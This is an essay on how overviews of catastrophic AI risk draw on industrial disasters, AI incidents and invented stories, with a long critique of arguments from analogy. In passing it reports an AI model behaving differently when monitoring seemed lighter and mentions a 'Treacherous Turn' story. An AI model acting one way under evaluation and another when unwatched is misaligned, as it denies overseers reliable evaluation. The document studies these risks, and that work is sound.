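# Historical disasters and short fictional stories in overviews of catastrophic AI risk

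## Which disasters and stories the overviews use

In overviews of catastrophic AI risk, researchers describe, usually for readers outside their field, how artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Two such overviews appeared in June 2023, a few weeks after leading scientists and executives signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No AI catastrophe had happened, so the authors illustrated the risks with disasters from other industries, small failures of existing AI systems, and short stories they made up.

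All of this material appears in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The three authors were at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the American nonprofit that had issued the public statement, and their paper is called "the CAIS overview" here. They first posted it in June 2023 and revised it later that year.

### The CAIS overview and its plan

Hendrycks and colleagues define catastrophic risk as the risk of events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. An existential risk is the risk of something worse, from which humanity could not recover because it had died out or, for example, come under a permanent dictatorship.

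The authors trace these risks to four sources. Malicious use is people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. In an AI race, competition pushes states or companies to deploy unsafe systems, even though the result benefits nobody. Organizational risks are accidents arising from complicated systems and the institutions that run them. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests and can no longer be controlled. The authors label these causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively, citing an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

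In a footnote on the first page, the authors explain that their group writes mostly for empirical AI researchers. This paper is for a wide audience because they think the topic matters to everyone, so they "use imagery, stories, and a simplified style". Each of the four main chapters follows roughly the same plan. It describes specific hazards, tells at least one story, makes practical suggestions, and ends with a "positive vision", a paragraph about a world where the risk is under control.

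The introduction adds a second reason, drawn from risk management, where people routinely ask what could go wrong before it does. It also acknowledges that some of the catastrophes it outlines are more likely than others and that some are incompatible with each other. The scenarios are therefore closer to a list of separate hazards than to a single prediction.

### Twelve historical cases

Past events appear on nearly every page of the CAIS overview, but it relies mainly on twelve cases, which it uses in three ways. Some open a section and come before the argument. Some support a claim, so a reader who skipped them would have less reason to believe it. Some are decoration, and the sentence beside them would be just as believable without them. Telling support from decoration is a judgement call, and some cases are support in one mention and decoration in another.

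| Case | Where it stands | Point the authors draw from it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Introduction; again under AI race | One officer's chance presence on a Soviet submarine averted nuclear war; rivalry took both sides to the brink | Opens the argument; supports a claim on its return |
| Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | Malicious use | Some groups want mass death and act on the wish | Opens the section; supports the claim about motive |
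| Stanislav Petrov's false alarm, 1983 | AI race (military) | An AI in Petrov's place could have answered a malfunction with nuclear war | Supports |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | AI race (military) | Automated systems that react to one another can magnify an ordinary fluctuation within minutes | Supports |
| Ford Pinto | AI race (corporate) | Pressure from imports led Ford to hurry out a car whose fuel tank could explode | Supports |
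| Boeing 737 MAX | AI race (corporate) | Rivalry with Airbus led to inadequate testing and pilot training; two crashes killed 346 people | Supports |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | AI race (corporate) | A pesticide company cut maintenance and training as profits fell; the leak killed thousands | Supports, loosely |
| Challenger, 1986 | Organizational risks | Expertise and good intentions do not rule out disaster, even with no rival to beat | Opens the section; supports two claims |
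| Chernobyl, 1986 | Organizational risks | Catastrophe can come without outside competition; a questioning attitude might have prevented it | Supports two claims |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Organizational risks | The same point about competition; a maintenance tag that hid indicator lights shows how trivial interactions mislead operators | Supports two claims |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | Organizational risks | Procedural failure and poor maintenance at a Soviet military facility led to at least 66 deaths | Decorates: a further instance of a point already made |
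| Volkswagen emissions scandal | Rogue AIs (deception) | A company can arrange to behave well only under test | Supports a claim about deception in general; decorates the claim about AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues place the three commercial disasters under the AI race and the nuclear, space and anthrax accidents under organizational risks, to show that competition causes disasters and that disasters also happen without it. Without the second point, organizational risk would start to look like a side effect of the race. Some of the cases don't fit this division neatly. In their account, the firm at Bhopal was saving money as its profits fell, which is commercial pressure but hardly a race to market. Three Mile Island is grouped with the organizational accidents, though a private utility ran it. They also write that keeping up the pace of launches had overtaken safety before the Challenger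 disaster, which is a kind of pressure even if it didn't come from a rival.

Nine of the twelve cases appear mainly under the AI race or organizational risks, while the chapter on rogue AIs has only one, about a car maker. This imbalance makes sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that malicious actors, competitive pressure and organizational failure accompany many dangerous technologies, whereas a system more intelligent than its makers, with its own goals, would be unique to AI. It calls the mechanisms in the rogue AI chapter more speculative. The history of engineering offers little on this subject, so the paper uses other kinds of history. It illustrates "proxy gaming", where a system maximizes the measure and misses the aim, with the bounty French officials in Hanoi paid on rat tails in 1902, which led residents to cut off the tails and let the rats live. It illustrates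 "goal drift", a change over time in what a group pursues, with Nazi Germany and the American Red Scare. These comparisons may help a newcomer understand the concepts, but they are weak reasons to expect the same from software.

Besides the twelve cases, the overviews make dozens of smaller references, many only a sentence long. These include lead, asbestos and thalidomide, as products whose harm took years to emerge, and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who, four years before he oversaw the first reactor, was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. At least one of the references is doubtful. To show how people defeat their own safeguards, the authors relate that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the unlock codes of its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. They attribute this to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, but state it as fact. The article they cite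 is titled "Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'", and they leave out the denial. Their point about human factors does not depend on the anecdote.

### The five stories

The invented stories stand apart from the running text, each under the label "Story" and a title:

- "Bioterrorism" is in the chapter on malicious use, after the passage on concentration of power.
- "Automated Warfare" is in the chapter on the AI race, at the end of its military half.
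- "Autonomous Economy" is in the same chapter, after the passage on evolutionary pressures among AI systems.
- "Weak Safety Culture" is in the chapter on organizational risks, after the discussion of what makes organizations safer.
- "Treacherous Turn" is in the chapter on rogue AIs, after the passage on deception.

Every story comes directly before the chapter's policy suggestions except "Automated Warfare", which leads into the discussion of the corporate race. Some hazards, including mass persuasion, totalitarian surveillance and proxy gaming, get no story. Only "Bioterrorism" has a preface, in which Hendrycks and colleagues call the story illustrative and hypothetical and explain that they kept it somewhat vague to avoid inspiring anyone.

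### Disasters, AI failures and inventions

A reader who skims a chapter may come away with a single impression that this sort of thing happens, but that impression comes from different kinds of material, each open to a different objection.

The disaster at the Bhopal chemical plant killed many people. Drawing a lesson about AI from it requires a historical analogy, which is an inference from a past case to a new one on the ground that the two share relevant features. A critic can accept the facts about Bhopal and still question whether a company training a language model resembles a company storing toxic gas in the respects that mattered.

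Some disasters outside AI, though, are relevant without an analogy. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway bears directly on one premise of the malicious use chapter, that some organized groups would kill indiscriminately if they could, because that premise is about people rather than AI. The attack doesn't show whether AI would have made the group more deadly.

The overviews use past AI failures as examples that don't require an analogy between AI and another technology. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. The company had described the underlying data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", but within 24 hours Tay was posting hateful messages it had picked up from hostile users. In another case, OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting text. Such training gives each output a numerical reward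 and adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. During a code cleanup, someone flipped the sign of the reward. Training then steered the model toward the outputs that should have scored worst, and overnight it began producing hate-filled and sexually explicit text.

These systems were clearly AI, but a day of offensive tweets and a night of obscene text are very far from catastrophe, so the argument has to explain how such failures could become catastrophic. Hendrycks and colleagues are open about this and set out to describe how "concrete, small-scale examples" might escalate. The OpenAI incident doesn't show whether a sign error in a far more capable system would escalate, or whether someone would notice within the hour and restart the run. It does show that a one-character mistake can invert what a system is trained toward while everything else seems to run normally, which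 an outsider might not have guessed.

Invented stories, usually called illustrative stories or vignettes, are short narratives that each show one way a risk could unfold, without claiming that it will. Both the AI system and the catastrophe in them are made up. Readers can check whether each step could follow from the one before, but they can't count any number of these stories as evidence that such a catastrophe has happened.

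None of these devices describes a real, large-scale disaster involving AI. The industrial disasters were large but did not involve AI, the Tay and flipped-sign incidents involved AI but were small, and the stories combine AI with large scale but are fictional. Some passages in the CAIS overview switch between real and imagined events within a paragraph, which makes it easy to let one kind of example make up for what another lacks. The account of Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false, is historical until its last sentence, which supposes an AI in his place and a nuclear war as the possible result. The paragraph on the flipped sign asks the reader to imagine a critical bug at an unnamed organization, then describes the real incident, and ends with a hypothetical accidental release of a lethal AI system. Every sentence in these passages is defensible, but readers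 could easily miss where the real events end and the imagined ones begin.

### How other overviews do it

The second overview of June 2023, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), came from two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. It classifies harms from what it calls societal-scale risks by who is accountable, using a chain of yes-or-no questions. A harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, if no single identifiable group is behind the technology. If there is such a group, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected", when its members did not expect a major impact on society, and Type 3, "worse than expected", when they expected a major impact but not a substantial risk. It is Type 4, willful indifference, when they expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm. Intended harm is Type 5 when the culprits are criminals and Type 6 when they are states.

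Critch and Russell's scheme makes little use of disasters. The 2010 Flash Crash opens the discussion of Type 1, and half a sentence mentions Chernobyl as an example of what happens when people fail to contain something powerful. The scheme relies much more on seven fictional stories, with titles such as "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", "The Cynical Email Helper" and "The Production Web", which they say are meant to illustrate how each type of risk could play out. All seven belong to Types 1 to 4. Critch and Russell decline to write a story about criminal weaponization because harm of that sort is "not difficult to envision". They don't include one about weaponization by states either, and don't explain why.

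That refusal implies that a story is worth including only when the reader cannot easily picture the mechanism. The rule is sensible, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not follow it. They wrote a story about bioterrorists, probably the easiest scenario in their paper to imagine, and then had to keep it vague for safety reasons. The two sets of stories also differ in how badly they end. In most of the *TASRA* stories, the damage is unemployment, mistrust or declining trade. Only "The Production Web", in which automated companies end up trading with one another and no longer need people, goes as far as possible extinction. The CAIS stories all end in catastrophe, except "Weak Safety Culture", which ends close to one.

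The overviews also differ in how they connect stories to arguments. After "The Production Web", Critch and Russell summarize the plot as a sequence of claims. AI spread while it was useful to its users. Competition for speed led institutions to hand over control gradually, and to prefer trading partners that had done the same. People could not agree on when or how far to slow down. Once the automated companies formed a closed loop, they had no commercial incentive to protect human well-being. A sceptic can therefore dispute a single step, such as whether the loop would ever close, without having to argue with a piece of fiction. Critch and Russell also interrupt the story at its turning point to say that what follows is only one way it could go. The CAIS overview puts the argument before each story, sometimes with a numbered summary of its premises, and adds no analysis afterwards, so readers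 have to match the plot to the premises themselves.

Both papers use the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off US share prices in minutes, before the market recovered. Critch and Russell treat the crash as an instance of the risk they are defining, harm from automated systems for which nobody in particular is responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a precedent for a "flash war" between automated militaries. Critch and Russell need only describe the crash correctly, but the comparison with war also assumes that weapons would behave like trading programs, so it is easier to challenge.

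*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, is a later survey and had more AI behaviour to draw on. It sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, and its stated aim is to connect existing harms and observed AI behaviour to plausible future outcomes. Its discussion of autonomous weapons includes Petrov, the Flash Crash and the nuclear arms race, for much the same purposes as in 2023. The section on cyber risk begins with a non-AI accident, a faulty software update by the security firm CrowdStrike that grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and did over five billion dollars of damage. The chapter uses the accident as evidence that computer networks are fragile even without AI. Like the point about Aum Shinrikyo's motives, this requires no analogy. An appendix presents two fictional scenarios, "The Production Web"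 again and "AI 2027", published in 2025, under the heading "Forecasting Scenarios", a bolder label than "illustrative".

The biggest change is that more AI cases are available. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues used Volkswagen's engine software as their example of a system that behaves well while being checked and differently afterwards. Two years later Grey and Segerie could cite controlled experiments on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's language model. It behaved as though it held certain values under evaluation, but showed different preferences when there were signs that monitoring was lighter. This is much closer than the Volkswagen case to the claim about AI. But it is a laboratory result in which nobody was harmed, so it raises the same question of scale as Tay and the flipped sign.

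## What a historical analogy can establish

Industrial disasters such as Bhopal are relevant to AI only by analogy. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, reviewing a book on analogical arguments, calls them much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments and notes that they typically appear in fields nobody understands well enough for anything more definitive. Catastrophic AI risk is such a field. A weak argument can still have some value, and how much depends on what the author uses the case for.

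### The form of the argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts with a source and a target that are alike in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, and the arguer concludes that the target has the same feature or a similar one. This conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true.

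The CAIS overview contains many arguments of this form, mostly squeezed into a sentence or two. After describing the 737 MAX crashes, Hendrycks and colleagues write: "We can imagine a future in which similar pressures lead companies to cut corners". The corner-cutting they have in mind is the release of unsafe AI. In full, the argument looks something like this:

| | Boeing and the 737 MAX (source) | A future AI company (target) |
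|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Close rivalry with Airbus | Close rivalry with other AI companies |
| Shared feature | Pressure to deliver quickly | Pressure to release quickly |
| Known difference | Engineers understand in detail how aircraft work | Developers cannot fully explain how their systems work |
| Projected feature | Inadequate testing and training, then two fatal crashes | Inadequate testing, then an unsafe system in use |

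In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse used tables like this to separate the resemblances across a row from the connections down a column. In the Boeing column, the connections are causal because rivalry created the hurry and the hurry led to poor testing. Hesse accepted an analogy only if the connections in the source were causal and there was no compelling reason to deny that the same causes could operate in the target. She also rejected it if someone had shown that the target lacked a feature essential to those causes.

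Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and inferred that it shared a thirteenth, being attracted by pointed metal. He knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. He then called for a test ("Let the experiment be made") rather than asking anyone to accept the inference from the analogy alone.

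The strength of an analogy depends on how its similarities and differences affect the conclusion, not on how many rows match in a table like the one above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, because it is now freezing. But cold is bad for life, so the argument works better for the warmer, less similar Mars of the past. The difference in the Boeing table also makes the conclusion more worrying. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that since nuclear reactors still have accidents even though engineers understand them well, nobody should expect better of a technology that its own makers find mysterious.

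Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, the book Easwaran reviewed, therefore starts from the columns. A good analogy needs a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the feature being inferred. There must also be some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. The Boeing analogy meets the first condition if the usual account of the crashes is right. Checking the second requires finding out whether AI companies cut testing when a rival is close behind, whether a regulator or a customer would stop them, and whether a serious flaw would show up before release.

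The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that any general rule governs these inferences. He holds that particular facts about the target justify each one. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that the moon had mountains. He could conclude this because light and shadow behave there as they do on Earth, where the sun strikes the peaks first. Bartha (2020) agrees that no general rule exists but still wants criteria for telling good analogies from bad ones.

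A historical case is most useful when there is little evidence about the subject it is compared to, and it should matter less as that evidence arrives. If researchers showed that hurried companies generally skimp on safety, and that AI companies are hurried, the conclusion about AI would follow without the Boeing case.

Even a good analogy usually makes its conclusion no more than plausible, which can mean either that the conclusion has gained some probability or just that it deserves investigation. Franklin used his analogy in the second sense, to argue for an experiment. The CAIS overview presents its scenarios as hazards to investigate rather than as forecasts, so its aim is mostly the same, and historical cases can serve it.

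### Five jobs for a case

Individual sentences in the overview often rely on a case to show more than that. The overview uses cases for at least five purposes, from explaining an idea to predicting the future, and the purposes closer to prediction require the case to show more.

A historical case can simply make an idea clear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that nations could develop advanced AI together, "similar to how CERN serves as a unified effort for researching particle physics". CERN, a European laboratory that many countries fund jointly, works well as an illustration because it is familiar and fits the idea, though an invented laboratory would have done almost as well. They then predict that such an effort would reduce the risk of an AI arms race. CERN does little to support that prediction, because no army was waiting for its results.

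One real example is enough to prove that something is possible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the Challenger disaster to show that "even with the best expertise and intentions, accidents can still occur". The example does show this, provided NASA had both the expertise and the intentions, and it refutes the view that talented, well-meaning people are enough to prevent accidents, in AI or any other field. But the same passage also says of accidents that "in fact, they are inevitable", which no number of examples could prove. That claim comes from a sociological theory of accidents and is only as well supported as the theory.

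To show a mechanism, an author has to trace the steps from cause to harm and find a counterpart for each step in the target case. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the maintenance tag at Three Mile Island "prevented operators from noticing that a critical valve was closed". These steps are specific enough to look for elsewhere, and OpenAI's flipped reward sign is a rough match: someone made a slip during routine work, the system did the wrong thing, and nobody stopped it until morning. The sentence therefore describes a mechanism by which small mistakes keep the people in charge from noticing a problem. The consequences depend on the system. Not noticing the problem contributed to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and let OpenAI's model generate obscene text overnight.

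A base rate is how often something happens among all comparable cases, so establishing one requires a count. The overview makes a claim of this type when it says that "Scientists, inventors, and experts often significantly underestimate the time it takes" for a breakthrough to arrive. "Underestimate" must be a mistake for "overestimate", because in the overview's examples the breakthroughs came sooner than expected. The Wright brothers put powered flight fifty years away, two years before they flew, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. These examples show how wrong an expert can be, but they can't support "often", because the overview doesn't count the experts who got the date right, or the inventions that came decades late or never came.

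A historical analogy needs the most support when it is used to make a prediction. It needs a mechanism or a base rate, preferably both, and a reason to think that conditions have not changed in some way that matters. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* predicts that firms which refuse to use AI will probably lose out to rivals that do, and compares them to a clothing maker that kept its hand looms while others wove by machine. It doesn't give the number of hand-weaving firms that closed or how long it took. It does assume that AI will come to work faster, more cheaply and better than people. A reader who accepts that assumption hardly needs the looms to accept the prediction, so the looms mostly illustrate the prediction rather than support it.

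### Counting only the disasters

The industrial accidents have the same problem as the forecasting examples. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the accidents because they ended badly, which social scientists call selection on the outcome. A list of disasters can't show how often cutting maintenance or rushing a design leads to disaster, because it leaves out the chemical plants that cut their maintenance budgets and leaked nothing, and the aircraft that were designed in a hurry and flew safely for thirty years.

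The Space Shuttle is a convenient example because the total number of flights is known exactly. NASA flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles: Challenger in 1986, after a seal failed in one of its boosters, and Columbia in 2003. That is about one loss in every 67 flights. Someone who read only about the losses would learn a good deal about how shuttles fail, but couldn't work out how often they fail without also knowing the number of flights.

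A rate of 1.5 percent isn't reassuring either, because the chance of at least one loss passes one half by the 47th flight. A rate that looks small for one attempt can be intolerable for a programme of many. The missing denominator therefore leaves the size of the danger open, and doesn't show that the paper exaggerates it.

Even with complete records, a failure rate depends on the unit counted. The space shuttle failed on two of its 135 flights. NASA lost two of the five shuttles it built for spaceflight, which is 40 percent. It ran only one shuttle programme, and that programme had fatal accidents. For AI, the unit might be a training run, a released model, a company or the whole technology, and the historical record doesn't determine which is right. If the harm is extinction, the whole technology seems the natural unit, which leaves only one trial.

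Adding more cases does not solve the problem. Logic textbooks advise that several analogies pointing the same way are stronger than one, which is sensible if some of them could have pointed the other way. The CAIS overview says history is "replete with examples" of products whose harm emerged late, and lists seven. Those seven are enough to show that early reassurance can be wrong, but even seventy examples found by the same method would not show how often it is wrong.

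"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also mentions successes. It says that some organizations run reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control for long periods without catastrophe, and it recommends copying them, but it does not weigh these successes against the failures.

Sceptics select their comparisons as well. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collect arguments against worrying about AI, including several analogies. One compares the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. They quote the reply that the situation is more like humanity preparing to move to Mars without considering what it will breathe. Another is that nobody rushed to write rules for aeroplanes before working out how to make them fly. They answer that AI is already in use, so safety work cannot wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arguments from analogy are always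 partisan in this way, with advocates stressing the similarities and critics the differences.

### How far a case should move a probability

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the effect of selection easier to see. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

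Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, then reads about a terrible accident from another industry in an overview of AI risk. If AI will cause a catastrophe, the overview was almost certain to include a suitable accident, say with 99 percent probability. If it won't, the probability was still high, say 95 percent, because history has plenty of accidents and none of them depended on AI. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.04, so the reader's estimate should rise from 10 percent to 10.4 percent.

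The numbers are invented, but any numbers that are close together give much the same result. Suppose instead that a safety test found a certain failure five times as often in systems that would later cause catastrophes as in harmless ones. Finding that failure once would raise the same reader's estimate from 10 percent to about 36 percent. The failure is stronger evidence than old industrial accidents because there would be just as many of those to cite whether or not the danger was real.

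In theory, reading about the Challenger disaster again should not shift the beliefs of someone who already knows about it, because it gives them no new evidence to condition on. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as one reason to doubt that analogies can confirm a hypothesis at all.

That seems to understate what readers can learn. Many people do not know why Challenger was lost. Someone who believed that first-rate engineers don't make fatal mistakes should drop that belief after reading about it, and may then reasonably become less confident in AI engineers. The case affects beliefs about AI by changing a general belief about organizations, so a fifth accident with the same lesson adds much less than the first.

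Some philosophers of science use analogy to help judge how plausible a hypothesis is before weighing the evidence. Bayes' theorem only revises a probability that somebody has already assigned, and a hypothesis that starts at practically zero will stay there through a great deal of evidence. Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies help show which hypotheses are serious enough to start higher. This is probably the best description of what historical disasters can do for AI risk. They are a reason not to dismiss the risk before looking at evidence about AI itself, but they help very little in deciding whether its probability is, say, 2 percent or 20 percent.

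### The gap in scale

The disasters in the CAIS overview are also far smaller than the catastrophes it warns about. The accidents' death tolls range from dozens at Sverdlovsk to thousands at Bhopal, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as widely considered the worst industrial disaster ever. The deliberate attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13. Hendrycks and colleagues give no figure for Chernobyl beyond "countless people" dead or ill, and none for Challenger, which had seven people aboard.

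The overview's bioterrorism story ends with millions dead, hundreds of times the toll at Bhopal, and human extinction would kill roughly a million times as many people as Bhopal did. No industrial accident in the paper comes close to a global catastrophe, so the accidents do not even show that industry can cause one.

Historical disasters can be defended as evidence for a mechanism, such as managers ignoring a warning or a company cutting maintenance, rather than for the magnitude of an AI catastrophe. The separate argument for magnitude is that software, unlike I-beams and O-rings, can copy itself, and a leaked AI system could spread beyond anyone's control because it is so easy to duplicate.

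This reply is correct but incomplete, and it shifts much of the burden of proof to the argument about AI. Something limited the damage in every one of these accidents. Bhopal's gas came from one plant and reached one city. A faulty aircraft can kill the people on board and some on the ground, but regulators can then stop the rest from flying. An argument for catastrophe has to show that no such limit would hold for AI, and the accidents provide no evidence about that. In Hesse's terms, the limit may be an essential difference, and it could count for or against the argument.

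The historical events in the overview that are on the right scale are diseases. The overview puts the Black Death at 200 million deaths, equivalent to four billion today, and notes that COVID-19 killed millions despite lockdowns. Pathogens also spread by copying themselves, which is much closer to the feature of AI that is supposed to make it dangerous. These diseases are better precedents for magnitude than any factory or rocket accident, but the Black Death was not an engineering failure, so little can be learned from it about corporate haste or safety culture. The paper includes cases that match an AI catastrophe in mechanism or in magnitude, but none that match in both.

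The absence of any past accident that killed everyone is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody could write an overview of AI risk after one. This applies only to extinction. Survivors would certainly have recorded an industrial accident that killed a tenth of humanity, and there hasn't been one.

### Whether an analogy needs close similarity

Hatz (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that much of the value of historical comparison doesn't depend on close similarity, whereas the discussion so far has tested analogies by whether source and target are alike in the ways that matter. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, and selected 43 papers and reports. They cover four areas: the early development of a transformative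 technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

Hatz agrees with critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology that AI is software with uses across the whole economy, that private companies develop it, and that inspectors can't detect it as they detect uranium. But Hatz holds that the two technologies need to be closely alike only for transferring a policy directly, and not for the literature's other uses of nuclear history, which are to supply concepts, to warn against policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals thinkable.

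The argument for historical analogy is strongest when the analogy is used to widen the range of policies people consider. After 1945 the American government seriously proposed, in the Baruch Plan, giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. This shows that a government can propose such a policy, however little a chip resembles a bomb. The plan failed, and the precedent doesn't make a similar proposal for AI likely to succeed.

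Analogies that borrow a concept are harder to assess. In later work with other co-authors, Hendrycks adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states refrain from racing for superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project. Borrowing the term doesn't show that the arrangement would deter anyone. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to identify an attack and retaliate. The AI version would presumably need each side to be able to notice a dangerous project in time and disable it. If those conditions don't hold, the concept is still clear, but the conclusion that states would be deterred is wrong.

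Warnings drawn from history also depend on the kind of causal similarity that Bartha asks for. One of the reviewed studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and warns against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. The lesson is sensible only because rivals in AI would plausibly resent such a proposal for the same reason.

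The disagreement may be partly about what "analogy" means. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines it as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Hatz is right that AI need not physically resemble a nuclear weapon for the history of nuclear weapons to be useful. But for that history to support warnings and strategic theories, AI must share the relations that produced the original outcome.

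Hatz also finds value in the differences between AI and the historical cases. Many authors conclude that an international agency modelled on nuclear inspection would struggle with AI, because software is hard to monitor and changes quickly. This removes a reason to expect such an agency to work, but doesn't establish that it would fail, since inspectors might find something else to count. Several of the reviewed authors propose counting advanced chips.

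Two features of Hatz's review limit what it can show about the method. Hatz included works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear domain and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, so the sample leans towards authors who found the analogy useful. These authors also draw different lessons from the same few years. On wartime secrecy, one finds that a physicist's early efforts had limited or ambiguous success, another stresses that Soviet spies got through anyway, and a third argues that secrecy damaged deliberation and trust. All three may be right, but a policymaker who reads only one will get different advice depending on which one it is. Some of the reviewed authors also admit that we can't observe what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, and that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

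### Analogies as a forecasting method

There is some experimental evidence on whether analogies help people predict. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others listed analogous cases, rated how similar each was to the target conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then worked out the forecast from those answers.

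Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, the figure was 60 percent. Working together did not help. Expertise also seems to help little without a method. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found that the experts did little better and that experience made no difference.

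The improvement is encouraging but not large, and the samples were small. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington on the same method, reports 45 percent accuracy for structured analogies, based on 60 individual forecasts, and about 33 percent for unaided experts, based on 96. If those forecasts were independent, the gap of about 12 percentage points would have a standard error of about 8, so luck could explain a fair part of it. The 60 percent figure calls for even more caution, because experts with close personal experience of a similar conflict may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the procedure.

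Overviews of AI risk do not follow this procedure. Their writers choose cases after deciding what to argue, do not rate how similar the cases are to AI, and leave out cases with harmless outcomes. They could improve on all three. For example, a writer could ask people who know the history of technology to list the closest precedents for AI before anyone mentions disaster, then record how each one turned out. That would at least show what share of the precedents ended in disaster. It would still differ greatly from the experiment, where each conflict had a short list of possible decisions and the researchers knew which one people had made. There are no past AI catastrophes against which to score forecasts.

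Role-playing was more accurate than analogies in the thesis. Students who acted out the parties to each conflict produced the right decision 62 percent of the time, although the experts had expected to be more accurate than students whichever method was used.

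## What the record says about Challenger and Chernobyl

Hendrycks and colleagues use Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak to show that an organization can cause a catastrophe even when it isn't competing with a rival. They cover all four in three paragraphs, and some of their omissions and errors affect whether the cases support that claim.

### The argument, premise by premise

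Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Sverdlovsk happened.
2. The people responsible were under little competitive or other outside pressure.
3. So catastrophic accidents can happen without such pressure.
4. Engineers understand AI less well than reactors and rockets, and the AI industry has laxer standards.
5. So AI developers could have a catastrophic accident even if nobody were racing.

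The claim about pressure depends on the history of Challenger and Chernobyl, unlike the comparison of AI with older kinds of engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues put the claim in more than one way. They write that NASA had no urgent need to outperform rivals when it launched Challenger. They write that Chernobyl was free of "the pressures of international competition", but also, more broadly, that it shows what can happen "in the absence of external pressures".

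A customer, a ministry, a budget or a promised date can hurry people as much as a competitor can, and an organization with no competitors may face all of them. If the four organizations had no competitors but were still under pressure, ending the AI race would remove only one cause of haste. If they were under no pressure, even an unhurried developer is in danger, and slowing down would not help much.

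### The joint that failed on Challenger

At launch, a shuttle had a solid-fuel booster on each side. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made each booster's motor from four steel cases stacked end to end, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Where two cases met, the rim of one slotted into the rim of the other. Two rubber O-rings, each running all the way round the booster, sealed the gap. Heat-resistant putty shielded the O-rings from the burning fuel.

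The rings had to move to seal. At ignition, hot gas pushed on the putty, the putty squeezed the air in front of it, and the air forced the first ring into the gap, with the second ring as a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Thiokol based the design mainly on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough at the joints to hold back most of the gas, whereas Thiokol's rings had only the putty in front of them and bore most of the pressure.

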